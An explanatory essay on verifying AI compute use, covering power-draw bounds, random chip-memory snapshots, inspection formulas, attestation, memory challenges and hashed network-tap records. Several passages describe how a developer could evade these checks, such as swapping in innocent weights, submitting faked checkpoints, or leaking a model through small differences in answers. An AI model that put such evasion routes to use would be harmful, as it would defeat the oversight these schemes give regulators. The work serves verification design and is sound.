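Power seems to offer a way round this, since every operation uses energy. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues write the relation as

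power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

Suppose a chip draws 700 watts, of which 200 are overhead. The remaining 500 watts power 5 × 10^14 operations a second if each operation uses one picojoule (10^−12 joules), or 10^15 if each uses half a picojoule. The power reading is the same in both cases. The actual energy per operation varies with the number format, the chip's voltage, the distance the data travels and even the values being multiplied, and an outside meter measures none of these.

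Kimpson and colleagues measured how much the energy used per operation varies on A100s, to find how much extra computation could go undetected in a power reading even when the auditor already knows that the declared work took place. In the worst case, their upper bound on hidden computation was 1.16 times the most the chips could have done in the declared number format. (It can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a faster format.) They also constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41 times that maximum. The upper bound fell to 0.059 times the maximum in the most favourable case, where the auditor could re-run the declared work under known operating conditions. For the 20,000 chips in the example, that would still be about 9 × 10^24 operations, enough to train GPT-3 about 30 times.

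To check only whether a run could have exceeded some limit, the auditor can ignore utilisation and assume that the chips ran at full speed. A US executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. In 90 days, 12,000 of the example chips couldn't have reached that number even at full speed. The full 20,000 could have, if they had stayed above 64 per cent of their peak rate. The peak rate used in such a calculation should be a high estimate. The *TRACE artifact*, a collection of code and results from a study of what auditors can learn from telemetry, uses deliberately high rates for its upper limits.

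### Many models fit one total

For an ordinary language model, a second formula connects the total to the model and its data:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. That makes two operations, and the backward pass adds about four. With a total of 6.2 × 10^25, parameters times tokens must come to about 10^25, which leaves many possibilities:

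| Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|
| 100 billion | 104 trillion |
| 500 billion | 21 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 10 trillion |
| 2 trillion | 5 trillion |

Other readings can shorten the list. Suppose the auditor knows that 128 chips share each copy of the model, and the memory counters show 141 GB in use on each chip. That is about 18 TB in total, enough for at most 1.3 trillion parameters at 14 bytes each. This rules out the last row, unless the developer keeps part of the model's state in the host computers' memory. But in a mixture-of-experts model, the formula counts only the parameters that each token passes through, so a model with 100 billion active parameters could have a trillion in total.

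The formula is more useful for testing a claim. Suppose the developer says that these chips trained an ordinary trillion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens. That run would have needed 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so the chips would have had to average 77 per cent of their peak rate for 90 days. This is well above the range assumed earlier, and the auditor should ask how the developer achieved it.

The power trace provides another test, because power draw rises and falls with each training step, so the steps can be counted. At one step per second, a 90-day run has about 7.8 million steps. If the developer declares a batch size of 4 million tokens, the data log should total about 31 trillion tokens. Neither test is exact, because restarts add operations and steps, and many training programs add operations by calculating some results twice to save memory.

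### Why activity doesn't identify the data

A developer could train the same model twice, once on cookbooks and once on code for breaking into computers. If both runs use sequences of the same length and the same number of sequences per batch, the chips multiply tables of numbers of the same sizes, in the same order, and exchange the same amount of data. The values in the tables differ, but telemetry records almost nothing about them.

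The traces won't be identical, because the values being multiplied slightly affect the power, but power also changes for other reasons. Kimpson built a reference from about four minutes of a model generating text, and repeated this on three different days. On average, 11 per cent of the rest of the same run did not match the reference, and neither did 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days. Any trace of the text would have to be distinguishable from that drift. Telemetry doesn't even separate some models well. In *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* (2026), a program trained only on Llama training runs classified the training of Qwen, a different model family, as similar.

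The readings also contain far too little information to recover the training text. The nine counters on each of 20,000 chips produce 180,000 numbers a second, most of them nearly the same from chip to chip. A run that trains on 10 trillion tokens in 90 days processes about 1.3 million tokens a second. Rahman and Tajdari consider this limit an advantage, since a developer can share telemetry without revealing its data or weights.

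The training text can sometimes affect the readings. In a mixture-of-experts model, the text determines which experts process it, so an unusual batch may overload some chips and leave others idle. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used these expert selections to reconstruct users' text, but an attacker who knows which experts handled each token has much more information than an auditor with one power reading a second. Example length can also affect the readings. If the program doesn't cut or pad examples to a standard size, long documents take longer to process than short ones, although a long cookbook and a long piece of malicious code would still look alike.

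Cankaya doubts that knowing a run's total operations, or the split between training and inference, would help much in enforcing rules about which models a developer may build and what it may use them for. His design calls for evidence that can identify each forward pass. That evidence has to come from the contents of the network traffic or the chips' memory.

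## Snapshots of chip memory

While a chip is training a model, its memory holds part of the current version of that model, so a copy of the memory is evidence of what the chip was working on. In Shavit's design, every chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it at the lowest level, copies the memory from time to time and keeps a hash of each copy.

### From interrupt to inspection

At every tick of the chip's clock, the firmware has a tiny chance of interrupting the work to copy the chip's memory. Shavit's calculations use a rate of 0.1 interruptions per chip per day, or one every ten days on average. The timing has to be random because developers who knew when the next copy was due could swap in the weights of an innocent model just beforehand.

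When the interruption comes, the chip freezes briefly and sends a copy of its piece of the weights, called a shard, to its host computer, which saves this weight snapshot in the developer's storage. The firmware also hashes the shard and stores the hash in a part of the chip's memory that only firmware can write to. This method suits a data centre with no outside connections. Alternatively, the chip signs the hash with a private key and sends it to a server that the auditor trusts. The chip can't resume work until the server confirms that the hash has arrived.

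The developer periodically reports these hashes, along with hashes of the training transcripts that explain them. The auditor picks some chips at random for physical inspection. An inspector checks that the serial number is the one requested, to make sure the developer hasn't secretly sold the chip, then reads the stored hashes and looks for signs of tampering. A developer who doesn't want inspectors in the building can send the server to a neutral site after removing sensitive parts such as storage drives. For every hash on an inspected chip, the developer must produce the matching snapshot and a transcript that accounts for it.

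The storage is manageable. In 90 days, 20,000 chips would make about 180,000 snapshots. If 128 chips share a trillion-parameter model at 2 bytes per weight, each snapshot is about 16 GB and the total is 2.8 PB, less than a tenth of the 30 PB that hourly checkpoints would need. The hashes on each chip would take up about 300 bytes. The developer has to keep the full snapshots, because a later replay may not reproduce them exactly.

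### What one shard can prove

A single shard can serve as a fingerprint of the whole run because the updates to each part of a model depend on the other parts. The gradient for a weight in the middle of the model depends on what the earlier layers passed to it and on how the later layers turned its output into an error. Each shard therefore depends on every batch so far and on all the other shards.

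A memory snapshot can help test a claim about the training data even if it comes from a chip that never handles the text. In a large cluster, only some of the chips receive the input data, which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists as an open problem for checking datasets. A chip that holds middle layers receives only numbers computed by other chips, but its weights still depend on the text.

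The auditor doesn't know the rest of the model, though, so the shard is useful only alongside the transcript. The auditor replays the declared training from the last checkpoint before the snapshot up to the moment of the snapshot, then measures how far the same piece of the resulting model is from the shard. A close match connects that chip to a full account of the run, including its data and settings.

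Shavit argues that matching only the shard the auditor holds is probably no easier for a cheating developer than matching the whole model, as long as the shard contains weights from more than one layer. If the developer starts from scratch, the shard is itself a small model that needs a believable training history. If the developer reuses the true history, the fake data must produce exactly the right gradients for the shard while the loss still falls plausibly. Inventing different weights for the surrounding layers doesn't help much, because those layers need a believable history too. This argument is an intuition rather than a proof, and it doesn't cover a shard taken from a single layer.

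### How many chips to inspect

The auditor needs to find only one chip that took a snapshot during a forbidden run. Shavit gives the number of inspections this requires as

s = [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H/(aTC))(1 − e^(−f·Tm)))] × (Tm/T)

The table defines the symbols and gives the values for two examples. The values of p, a, f and Tm are Shavit's in both.

| Symbol | Meaning | GPT-3-sized run | Run of 5 × 10^26 operations |
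|---|---|---|---|
| p | Desired chance of catching the run | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| H | Operations in the run | 3.14 × 10^23 | 5 × 10^26 |
| a | Operations one chip can do in a day | 8.64 × 10^19 | 8.64 × 10^19 |
| T | Length of the run in days | 30 | 90 |
| C | Chips the auditor samples from | 100,000 | 10 million |
| f | Snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Tm | Length of a monitoring period in days | 30 | 30 |
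| s | Chips to inspect in each monitoring period | about 2,000 | about 125 |

H/(aT) is the smallest number of chips that could finish the run in T days. Dividing it by C gives the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part. The chance that a chip took at least one snapshot in Tm days is 1 − e^(−f·Tm), which is 0.95 here. Multiplying these two chances gives q, the chance that one inspection finds evidence. The chance that all s inspections find nothing is (1 − q)^s. Setting this equal to 1 − p and solving for s gives the part of the formula in square brackets. Because the hashes stay on the chips, the inspections can be spread over the monitoring periods that the run spans, so the formula multiplies by Tm/T.

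In the GPT-3 example, the run needs at least 121 of the 100,000 chips, so q is 0.00121 × 0.95, or 0.00115. The formula then gives 1,999 inspections every 30 days, which means inspecting 2 per cent of all the chips to catch a run that used about 0.1 per cent of them.

The larger run needs at least 64,300 of the ten million chips, and q is 0.0061. The auditor therefore needs 376 inspections over 90 days, or about 125 in each 30-day period. This is a sixteenth as many inspections for a hundred times as many chips, because the run is about 1,600 times as large.

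Both figures cautiously assume that the chips run at full speed. If they ran at 40 per cent of full speed, the developer of the larger run would need two and a half times as many chips, so 50 inspections per period would be enough.

Suppose a rule forbids training runs above H operations. A snapshot taken before a run passes H does not prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped in time. The formula's guarantee therefore applies only to runs that reach at least 2H, and H in the formula refers to the second half of the run. An auditor who wants to catch a run as it passes the limit can set H to half the limit. To detect it earlier, the auditor can use a smaller fraction and inspect chips on a rolling basis.

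Some entries in Shavit's table of examples don't follow the exact formula. For a run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations among 100,000 chips, the table lists 60 inspections a year, while the formula gives about 45. The higher figure comes from replacing ln(1 − q) with −q. This approximation works well when q is small, but here the run uses almost half the chips and q is 0.47. The mistake is harmless, since it only makes the auditor inspect more chips than necessary.

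Using fewer chips for longer does little to hide a training run. With half as many chips, each inspection is half as likely to hit one of them, but the run lasts twice as long, so the auditor gets twice as many tries. Shavit finds that the chance of detection falls by less than 5 per cent even when the run takes 100 times as long. Spreading the run over more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely.

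Splitting a run among several companies hides it better if the auditor checks only one of them, so an international auditor might treat all the world's chips as one pool, as in the ten-million-chip example. Shavit estimates that catching a run of about 10^25 operations anywhere in such a pool, with chips three times as fast as an H100, would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, that would require 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 in 2021.

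### Reading the right memory without stalling the run

The firmware has no built-in way to locate the weights, because each training program arranges the chip's memory differently. Shavit suggests saving the regions that the developer says contain weights, together with the compiled code that was running. An auditor can later match this code to the developer's source code and work out how it used the memory. Under a stricter alternative, a server that the auditor trusts would check and sign each program in advance, and the firmware would run only signed programs. Apple restricts iPhone apps in a similar way.

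Copying the entire memory avoids the question. Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG) is a proposal for tamper-resistant monitoring hardware on AI chips. In *Part II* of a series on FlexHEG, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose that the developer produce full memory snapshots at an audit. But a full snapshot of a chip with 141 GB in use would be almost nine times as large as the 16 GB of weights in the earlier example.

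Interruptions can also waste computing time, because chips in a training run work in step and may all have to wait while one copies its memory. At 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, a cluster of 20,000 chips has 2,000 interruptions a day, or one every 43 seconds. If each one stopped the whole run for a second, the developer would lose 2.3 per cent of its computing time. With 100,000 chips, the loss would be 11.6 per cent. Shavit thinks developers would accept an overhead of 1 per cent much more readily than one of 20 per cent.

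The simplest remedy is to take fewer snapshots and inspect more chips. In the GPT-3 example, cutting f from 0.1 to 0.02 reduces interruptions by a factor of five but raises inspections per month from 2,000 to about 4,200. The auditor could also coordinate less frequent snapshots from a central server, but the developer might then delay the server's signal while swapping the weights.

### Chips that keep no log

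The formula covers only chips that take snapshots and that the auditor knows about. In the larger example, a developer could do the whole run on 64,300 other chips at full speed, or about 161,000 at 40 per cent. Even the larger number is only 1.6 per cent of the ten million, so a small gap in coverage matters.

Scientists use the same accelerators as AI developers for work such as climate modelling, and the firmware has no simple way to tell whether a program is training a neural network. Shavit accepts that some chips will have to be exempt until there is a reliable method. Until then, the auditor could say only that no forbidden training took place on the monitored chips, and would have to press developers to enrol more over time.

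Having every chip occasionally save its memory and code, whatever it is doing, could shrink the exemption, with the snapshots from training identified later. Compilers for other kinds of work could also sign the programs they produce. Inference is easier to handle because the chip holds a model's weights, and the auditor can ask for that model's training history in the usual way. For schools and small laboratories, Shavit suggests exempt chips with connections too limited for a large training run, although the auditor would still need some way to confirm how the chips had been connected.

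Chips sold before the scheme begins are a bigger problem. Hundreds of thousands were already in use in 2023, many without the necessary security features, and governments may not be able to find them all. They matter less as newer chips outperform them. Petrie and Aarne cite an Epoch AI analysis, which estimates that a new generation takes 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old one from frontier training if the growth in computing power continues. Until then, the old chips set a lower limit on the size of run that the auditor can reliably detect.

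Retrofitting can help with old chips that can still be found. Shavit proposes permanently attaching such a chip to a host processor that has the missing features. Petrie and Aarne consider a card that plugs into a spare slot in the server and reads the accelerator's memory directly, which Nvidia's chips already allow outside devices to do. But the readings pass through other components before they reach the card, so a sophisticated developer might be able to fake them. Nvidia's privacy mode also blocks this access, at least in the version that Petrie and Aarne describe.

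Random sampling can't find chips that the developer never declares, because it only draws from the list of declared chips. Shavit proposes a register that begins at the factory. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips at 14 nanometres or below, the sizes used for efficient training. Monitors would count the wafers at these plants and follow them through cutting and packaging to the first owner. If any went missing, the last holder would be responsible. Owners would report later sales and losses, and each inspection would confirm one entry in the register.

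A register started now would miss chips that have already been diverted. O'Gara and colleagues cite evidence from 2023 of large-scale diversion of AI chips to countries under US export controls. They suggest that chips could prove their location by answering messages from servers in known places, with each reply signed by a key unique to the chip. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometres of cable away. This helps an auditor keep track of known chips that support the method, but it doesn't locate chips that never answer.

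### Whether to trust the log

A developer could try to avoid snapshots by installing different firmware. Secure boot is meant to prevent this. When the chip starts, it checks the firmware for the manufacturer's signature and runs only signed firmware. If the manufacturer signs only firmware that takes snapshots, the developer has no alternative to install. Nvidia used a similar mechanism to stop buyers of some graphics cards from mining cryptocurrency at full speed.

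Manufacturers have already signed older firmware versions with no snapshot function, so the chip also has to block downgrades, which it can do by storing a minimum version number in protected memory. A developer might still put off the update until just before an inspection, so Shavit wants chips to prove early on, over a network, that they are running the new firmware.

The proof would be an attestation. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains how it works in trusted execution environments (TEEs), the protected areas that many current processors offer. As the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it and combines that hash with the value already in a special register:

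new value = hash(old value, hash of the next program)

The final value depends on every program in the sequence and on their order. The chip signs this value and a random number from the auditor, using a key certified by the manufacturer. The random number prevents the developer from reusing an old report. Nvidia's H100 can attest to its own identity and firmware, and the host can bundle that report with its own.

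From secure boot and attestation, an auditor can learn which chip is in the machine, what firmware it has, and what software it started with, but not what happened next. They don't save the weights, count operations, or list the training data. An attacker who takes control of the operating system after startup can change the software without changing the attestation report. A separate virtual machine on the same hardware can also run a different model without appearing in the first one's report. Gloria Z calculates that 1 per cent of a 10,000-chip data centre, hidden in this way, could do 10^24 operations in roughly 100 days.

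Software can add some of the missing history. Petrie and Aarne describe a system from the company EQTY Lab in which keys in the processors sign a record of the software at the start, and a temporary key then signs any code and data the machine loads for training. This gives the auditor a list of inputs, but a developer can run other work without the system. The version of Nvidia's privacy mode available in April 2025 covered only one server at a time, and Nvidia didn't claim that it could withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

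All of this depends on trusting the manufacturer. As Gloria Z notes, anyone who can certify a chip's key can create valid reports about any software, even without having a chip. A manufacturer could also help its government by signing firmware with a hidden way to turn off the snapshots. Shavit recommends open designs for the security parts of a chip, such as Google's OpenTitan, so that rivals can look for backdoors themselves. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three monitoring processors from different manufacturers that run the same instructions and vote on the result.

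An open chip design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. Cankaya points to researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the traces of other elements that control how silicon conducts. They added no circuits and left the layout alone, so the change was nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. For about thirty years, arms-control researchers have tried to build electronics that two rival states could both trust, and they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya concludes that rivals should stop trying to agree on a trusted accelerator. In his design, each side relies on its own simple hardware and cross-checks the other's results.

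Even trustworthy firmware is vulnerable to a developer with lab equipment and plenty of time. In one common attack, the developer replaces the firmware and then disturbs the chip's voltage just as it checks the signature, which can make the check pass. Shavit concedes that no chip is safe from an owner with unlimited access. But most physical attacks leave damage that an inspector would find, especially if the chip's packaging shows when someone has opened it. Finding one altered chip is as good as finding one incriminating snapshot, so the inspection formula applies to tampering too, but only when the attack leaves a trace.

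A secure enclosure makes such attacks harder. Some enclosures contain a fine conducting mesh and erase the secret keys if anyone cuts it. In others, the chip derives its key from the electrical properties of the enclosure, so breaking in destroys the key even without a battery. An enclosure for AI chips also has to let heat out, up to 1,200 watts from one Nvidia B200. Petrie and Aarne think that a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available today, but they can't say how much it would cost per chip. That cost matters because a forbidden run at the scale of the larger example would need tens of thousands of altered chips.

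### The FlexHEG version

The FlexHEG proposal, which the British research agency ARIA commissioned, moves recording from the accelerator's firmware to a small separate computer called the guarantee processor. This processor sits in a sealed, secure enclosure with one or more accelerators. Because it is simple, its designers can publish the plans without revealing an accelerator maker's secrets.

Petrie and Aarne adopt Shavit's random snapshots for logging and suggest recording which programs the chip ran and which other chips it communicated with. The logs could stay on site, like an aircraft's black box, until an incident gives the auditor reason to open them, or the auditor could receive them after a delay, when the developer's methods are no longer new. Petrie and Aarne warn that reading such logs by hand would take skilled engineers a lot of time.

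A full list of operations would also be large. At their rough estimate of 10 kilobytes a second per chip, 100,000 chips would produce 1 GB a second, or nearly 8 PB in 90 days. The guarantee processor could check the list by recomputing a random sample of the results.

For a rule about total computing, the log can be much shorter. Petrie and Aarne sketch a scheme in which each guarantee processor counts its own chip's operations and attaches the count to any data it sends. To avoid counting the same operations twice, each processor keeps a separate count for every chip, replaces an old count when a higher one arrives, and adds them up only at the end. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. The separate counts add up to 3,000. If each message contained only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000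 and get 5,000. For a million chips, the list of counts takes up only about 30 MB.

The count can't include work done on outside machines, so a developer could train a model up to the limit, export it, and bring it back as "new data" for another run. As a defence, the system could require developers to give an auditor the hash of any large input some months before using it. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month wait, reaching 10^27 operations by repeated restarts would take about 30 months.

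Most of this exists only on paper. Petrie and Aarne mention one FlexHEG prototype, which takes detailed power measurements. It doesn't take memory snapshots.

### Timed questions about memory

Snapshots rely on something inside the chip to report its contents accurately, while a memory challenge relies on the speed of the hardware. The auditor's device sends an unpredictable question about data that the developer says is in a chip's memory, such as a particular stretch of the weights, and times the answer. The answer takes longer if the data has to be fetched from somewhere else.

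According to Cankaya, a server's own memory responds in 70 to 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), while fetching the data from another server's memory adds 1,000 to 2,000 nanoseconds. One of the fastest solid-state drives takes at least 3,000. Timing on a carefully tuned connection varies randomly by tens to the low hundreds of nanoseconds, so the delay from fetching data elsewhere should be measurable in principle.

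A correct answer shows that the declared model is in memory, but not that it is the only model there. To rule out a second model, the auditor can fill all the memory with random data that the machine can't compress, then ask about random parts of it. If the answers are correct and on time, there is no room for anything else. This also erases the memory's previous contents. Cankaya estimates that the process would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their drives, and normal work would have to stop while it ran.

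A challenge reveals only what is in memory when the auditor issues it, so one issued after training can't show what was there during the run. Challenges provide a record of a run only if the auditor repeats them during training and keeps hashes of the answers. Each answer then has to match the developer's transcript, much as a snapshot does.

Experiments so far have put the timing device very close to the memory. Cankaya describes one system, SAGE, that keeps all of a GPU's processors busy with a test calculation while a protected program on the same machine times it. Another, TrustCheckpoints, uses a small external computer on a dedicated link to distinguish a chip's internal memory from the memory beside it. The engineering company Amodo Design is in the early stages of testing memory wipes for AI verification. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has shown that a device elsewhere on the network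 can distinguish one server's memory from another's. Installing a device in every server would be expensive.

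## Hashed records of network traffic

A log kept on a chip is only as trustworthy as the chip, and many chips can't keep one. An auditor can instead use network taps to record the traffic on the cables, which requires no changes to the chips. The auditor receives only hashes of the traffic.

Network taps work well for chips that are already in use because they need no new firmware. But they only work if the data has no other way out, so inspectors also have to watch for untapped cables, hidden radios and people carrying out drives.

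Data centres have external ("north-south") traffic, which passes between the building and the outside world, and internal ("east-west") traffic, which passes among the accelerators or between them and storage. Most design work so far concerns external traffic.

### From a packet to a challenge

Cankaya and colleagues call their device for external traffic the Secure Gateway Device. A customer's question to a language model crosses the internet encrypted, and computers at the edge of the data centre decrypt it. The gateway sits just behind those computers, so it handles readable text. The answer leaves by the same route, in small chunks called packets. Each packet consists of a payload, here a piece of the answer, and headers, which hold the address and other delivery details.

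The gateway hashes the payloads in groups. Suppose each group has 150 packets, with one token per packet. If the model gives a 120-token answer to one prompt and then a 70-token answer to another, the first hash covers the whole first answer and tokens 1 to 30 of the second. The next hash starts at token 31. Smaller groups reduce the work per check but produce more hashes to store. With one hash a month, the auditor would have to go through a month of traffic to check any part of it.

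The gateway sends the hashes to the auditor over a separate optical fibre, and the developer receives a copy. The gateway doesn't timestamp the hashes, because the last digits of a precise timestamp could hide a message. Instead, both parties note when each hash arrives. The developer also recomputes the hashes from its own record of the traffic to confirm that the gateway sent nothing else.

A hash doesn't show whether it covers an answer, a software update or part of a model, so the developer writes a manifest, a list that matches hashes to pieces of work. Cankaya proposes a private version with details such as the tokens, and an optional public version with general labels. The public version might label one range of hashes as a reply to a prompt and the next as a file download, so the auditor can ask for a particular kind of traffic. The auditor doesn't have to trust the labels, because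 a check would expose a false one.

Months later, the auditor challenges the first hash from the example. The developer looks it up in the manifest and sends an isolated checking environment both prompts, the relevant parts of both answers, and the settings for re-running the model. Computers there rebuild the 150 payloads, hash them, and compare the result with the auditor's stored hash. They also reassemble the answers, compare them with the manifest, and re-run the model to see whether it produces the same tokens.

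Missing payloads or a wrong hash are a clear failure, but a re-run that gives different tokens is harder to interpret. The developer may have lied about the model or its settings, or the equipment may have malfunctioned, so Cankaya calls for an investigation. The two sides would have to agree on the procedure in advance. Otherwise a developer who cheated could blame every mismatch on faulty equipment, or a real fault could end the agreement.

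### Checking each other's devices

Two rival states would both have reason to distrust the gateway, because it might skip traffic the auditor needs to check or leak the developer's secrets to the auditor. Cankaya and colleagues therefore let each side supply its own devices and give the other side a copy of whatever those devices send.

Optical splitters make the copies. In the simplest type, two glass fibres are fused along part of their length, and some of the light crosses from one to the other. A splitter has no electronics, and an inspector can check it with a microscope.

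The auditor's processor computes the hashes, and a splitter on its output gives the developer a copy. A rigged processor could still leak information by sending correct hashes slightly early or late, or by subtly altering the light that carries them. The developer therefore supplies a device that converts the light into an electrical signal and back, and sends the hashes on at fixed times. This device could alter the hashes, so a second splitter returns a copy of its output to the auditor's processor for comparison. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* calls this arrangement "watching the watchers".

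Packet headers can also carry hidden messages. A computer that opens a connection picks a port number for it, and choosing 5000 rather than 5001 can signal one bit. At 1,000 connections a second, that adds up to about 10 MB a day. The gateway overwrites such fields and sends the packets on at a steady pace. A device that cleans traffic this way is called an active warden.

The new header values have to be random, because predictable ones would help outsiders hijack a connection. The developer and the auditor generate them jointly, because if one side chose them, it could use them to send messages. Each side commits to a random number, both reveal their numbers, and the gateway writes a 1 wherever the bits differ and a 0 wherever they match. If the developer's number is 0110 and the auditor's is 1100, the result is 1010. Neither side can control the result, because each commits before learning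 the other's number.

The auditor might also try to guess what data was hashed. If a packet's format is predictable except for one token from a vocabulary of 200,000, it has only 200,000 possible payloads, and the auditor could hash them all. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a single specialised chip could recover meaningful text shorter than seven tokens within a month. Hashing packets in groups of 100 prevents this.

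### What the external record costs

Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage for a data centre with 100,000 of Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second. They assume that every token leaves in its own packet with about 200 bytes of text, nearly all of it formatting.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing traffic | 100,000 × 2,000 × 200 bytes | 40 GB a second |
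| Contents the developer stores | 40 GB × 31.5 million seconds | about 1,260 PB a year |
| Hashes, one per packet | 6.3 × 10^15 × 32 bytes | about 200 PB a year |
| Hashes, one per 100 packets | 200 PB ÷ 100 | about 2 PB a year |

Hard drives to store the contents would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. The real cost should be far smaller, because the estimate assumes that every chip works at full capacity all year and leaves out compression. A developer could also store only the tokens and regenerate the formatting around them.

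The taps themselves look even cheaper. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, calculates that 256 GPUs serving a language model send out about 0.77 gigabits a second, or roughly 600 gigabits a second for 200,000 GPUs. Cankaya had no data on what else crosses the edge of an AI data centre, so the cost estimate allows for 100 times as much traffic. The parts would still cost only $885,000, about 0.01 per cent of the $9.3 billion that Epoch AI estimates for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre. This doesn't include guards, shielding or inspections, which may well cost more than the taps.

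### Why inference is easier to record than training

During inference, prompts enter and answers leave as external traffic, so this traffic contains most of what the auditor wants to check. Re-running the model with the same prompts and settings should account for the answers, and any other outgoing traffic needs an explanation. The monitored perimeter can be as small as a few hundred accelerators, because a group of that size can hold a whole model and its heavy internal traffic never has to cross a network tap.

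The gateway doesn't stop a developer from running a forbidden job inside the perimeter, but it makes the results hard to get out. The biggest remaining gap is in the answers. If re-runs aren't exact, the check has to tolerate small differences, and a developer could hide data in them. Exact re-runs would close this gap. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that it could leak about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 GPUs at full capacity, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a 1 TB model in less than three days.

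Other routes are much slower. Faked hardware failures could carry about a kilobit a day. In the laboratory, radio signals from a computer's memory have carried about 1,000 bits a second over 3 metres. At that rate, sending the same model would take about 250 years.

A training run may need very little external traffic. The code and data go in, and months later a model comes out. A gateway around the whole cluster can still give the auditor useful evidence, such as a dated commitment to the training text if that text arrives through it. But the gateway doesn't record the training steps inside the cluster.

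The perimeter also has to enclose every chip in the run, because different copies of the model exchange gradients at each step. If the auditor wants smaller perimeters, or evidence of the steps themselves, the taps have to go on internal links. A tap misses any traffic that stays on one side of it. A pod of Google's TPUs can contain more than 9,000 chips, and Cankaya warns that an entire frontier run could take place inside one pod without sending traffic through a tap between pods.

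The links to storage, which carry the datasets that the chips load and the checkpoints they save, are the easier place to start. The 14 TB checkpoints from the earlier trillion-parameter example, saved once an hour, average only about 31 gigabits a second. Storage traffic comes in bursts, but several groups of chips can share hashing equipment. Cankaya estimates that hashing all of it would cost 0.3 to 0.5 per cent of the data centre's total cost. The developer would keep the checkpoints anyway, and the auditor would get hashes of them from a device that the developer doesn't control.

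### The traffic in one training step

Gradient traffic is much larger. Suppose 20,000 chips train an ordinary trillion-parameter model, with 128 chips sharing each copy. That makes 156 copies, with 32 chips left over. Each copy processes its own part of a 4-million-token batch, and then the program must add up the gradients from all 156 copies.

In a common method, the 156 chips that hold the same piece of the model form a ring, and each cuts its gradients into 156 slices. The chips pass slices to their neighbours 155 times, adding their own values as they go, until every slice has been summed on some chip. Another 155 transfers then bring the finished sums to all the chips. Each chip therefore sends

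2 × (N − 1)/N × G

where N is the number of copies and G is the size of the gradients on one chip. The table assumes 2 bytes per gradient and chips that achieve 40 per cent of a peak rate of 10^15 operations a second.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients on one chip (G) | 1 trillion × 2 bytes ÷ 128 | 15.6 GB |
| Data each chip sends per step | 2 × 155/156 × 15.6 GB | 31 GB |
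| Data all chips send per step | 156 × 128 × 31 GB | about 620 TB |
| Length of a step | (6 × 10^12 × 4 × 10^6) ÷ (20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) | 3 seconds |
| Data sent in 90 days | 2.6 million steps × 620 TB | about 1.6 billion TB |

This averages about 207 TB a second. Under the assumptions of Cankaya and colleagues, the same number of chips doing inference would send 8 GB a second to the outside world, about 26,000 times less. The 207 TB figure excludes traffic among the 128 chips that share a copy. Lower-precision gradients would reduce the traffic, and larger batches would mean fewer exchanges, but neither would reduce it 26,000-fold.

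Hashing so much data would take thousands of processors, but storing it would be harder. At €500 for a 28 TB drive, storing 1.6 billion TB would cost about €29 billion, whereas the 20,000 chips and their share of the building would cost roughly $930 million at Colossus 1 prices. Half of the traffic is the same finished sums being sent to different copies, so the developer could store those once, but that would only halve the storage cost. Instead of storing the traffic, the developer could regenerate it when challenged, provided every bit came out the same.

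Cankaya therefore proposes recording only a sample of the traffic. Each link between groups of 256 GPUs gets a splitter, and an optical switch connects one randomly chosen link at a time to the recording equipment, so the developer can't predict which link will be next. The estimated cost is about $25,000 per group, or 0.2 per cent of the price of the hardware and its share of the building. A sample of 0.01 per cent of the traffic in the example would take up about 160 PB, a little over five times as much as the hourly checkpoints.

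A captured piece of gradient can serve much the same purpose as a weight snapshot, because it depends on the current weights and the batch. The developer can label each transfer with its job, layer and step. Without these labels, the auditor would have to search an enormous replay for a match. The sampling equipment could also save the captured data itself, which would remove the need to regenerate it exactly. However, the storage would then contain the developer's secrets and have to stay inside the secure site.

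### What a matching hash proves

If the developer supplies data that matches a hash, the auditor knows that those bytes passed the tap at about the recorded time, but not yet what computation produced them.

Suppose a developer trains a forbidden model but writes checkpoints from an innocent run to storage every hour, with a manifest that describes them as the cluster's work. Every hash will match. To detect this, the auditor has to replay the training between two checkpoints, or compare a sampled gradient with what the declared run should have produced at that step. Gradients are harder to fake, because the chips need the real ones to train the forbidden model. But if the auditor samples only the storage links, the developer could submit checkpoints that it prepared elsewhere, and even a successful replay wouldn't show that this cluster produced them.

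Taps also can't record work that sends no data through them. Nvidia's larger systems connect 72 GPUs in one rack with copper cables, and Cankaya expects future racks to be able to train a model that would count as frontier today. The auditor would then have to rely on the rack's external and storage traffic, or account for the chips' time in some other way.

### What exists so far

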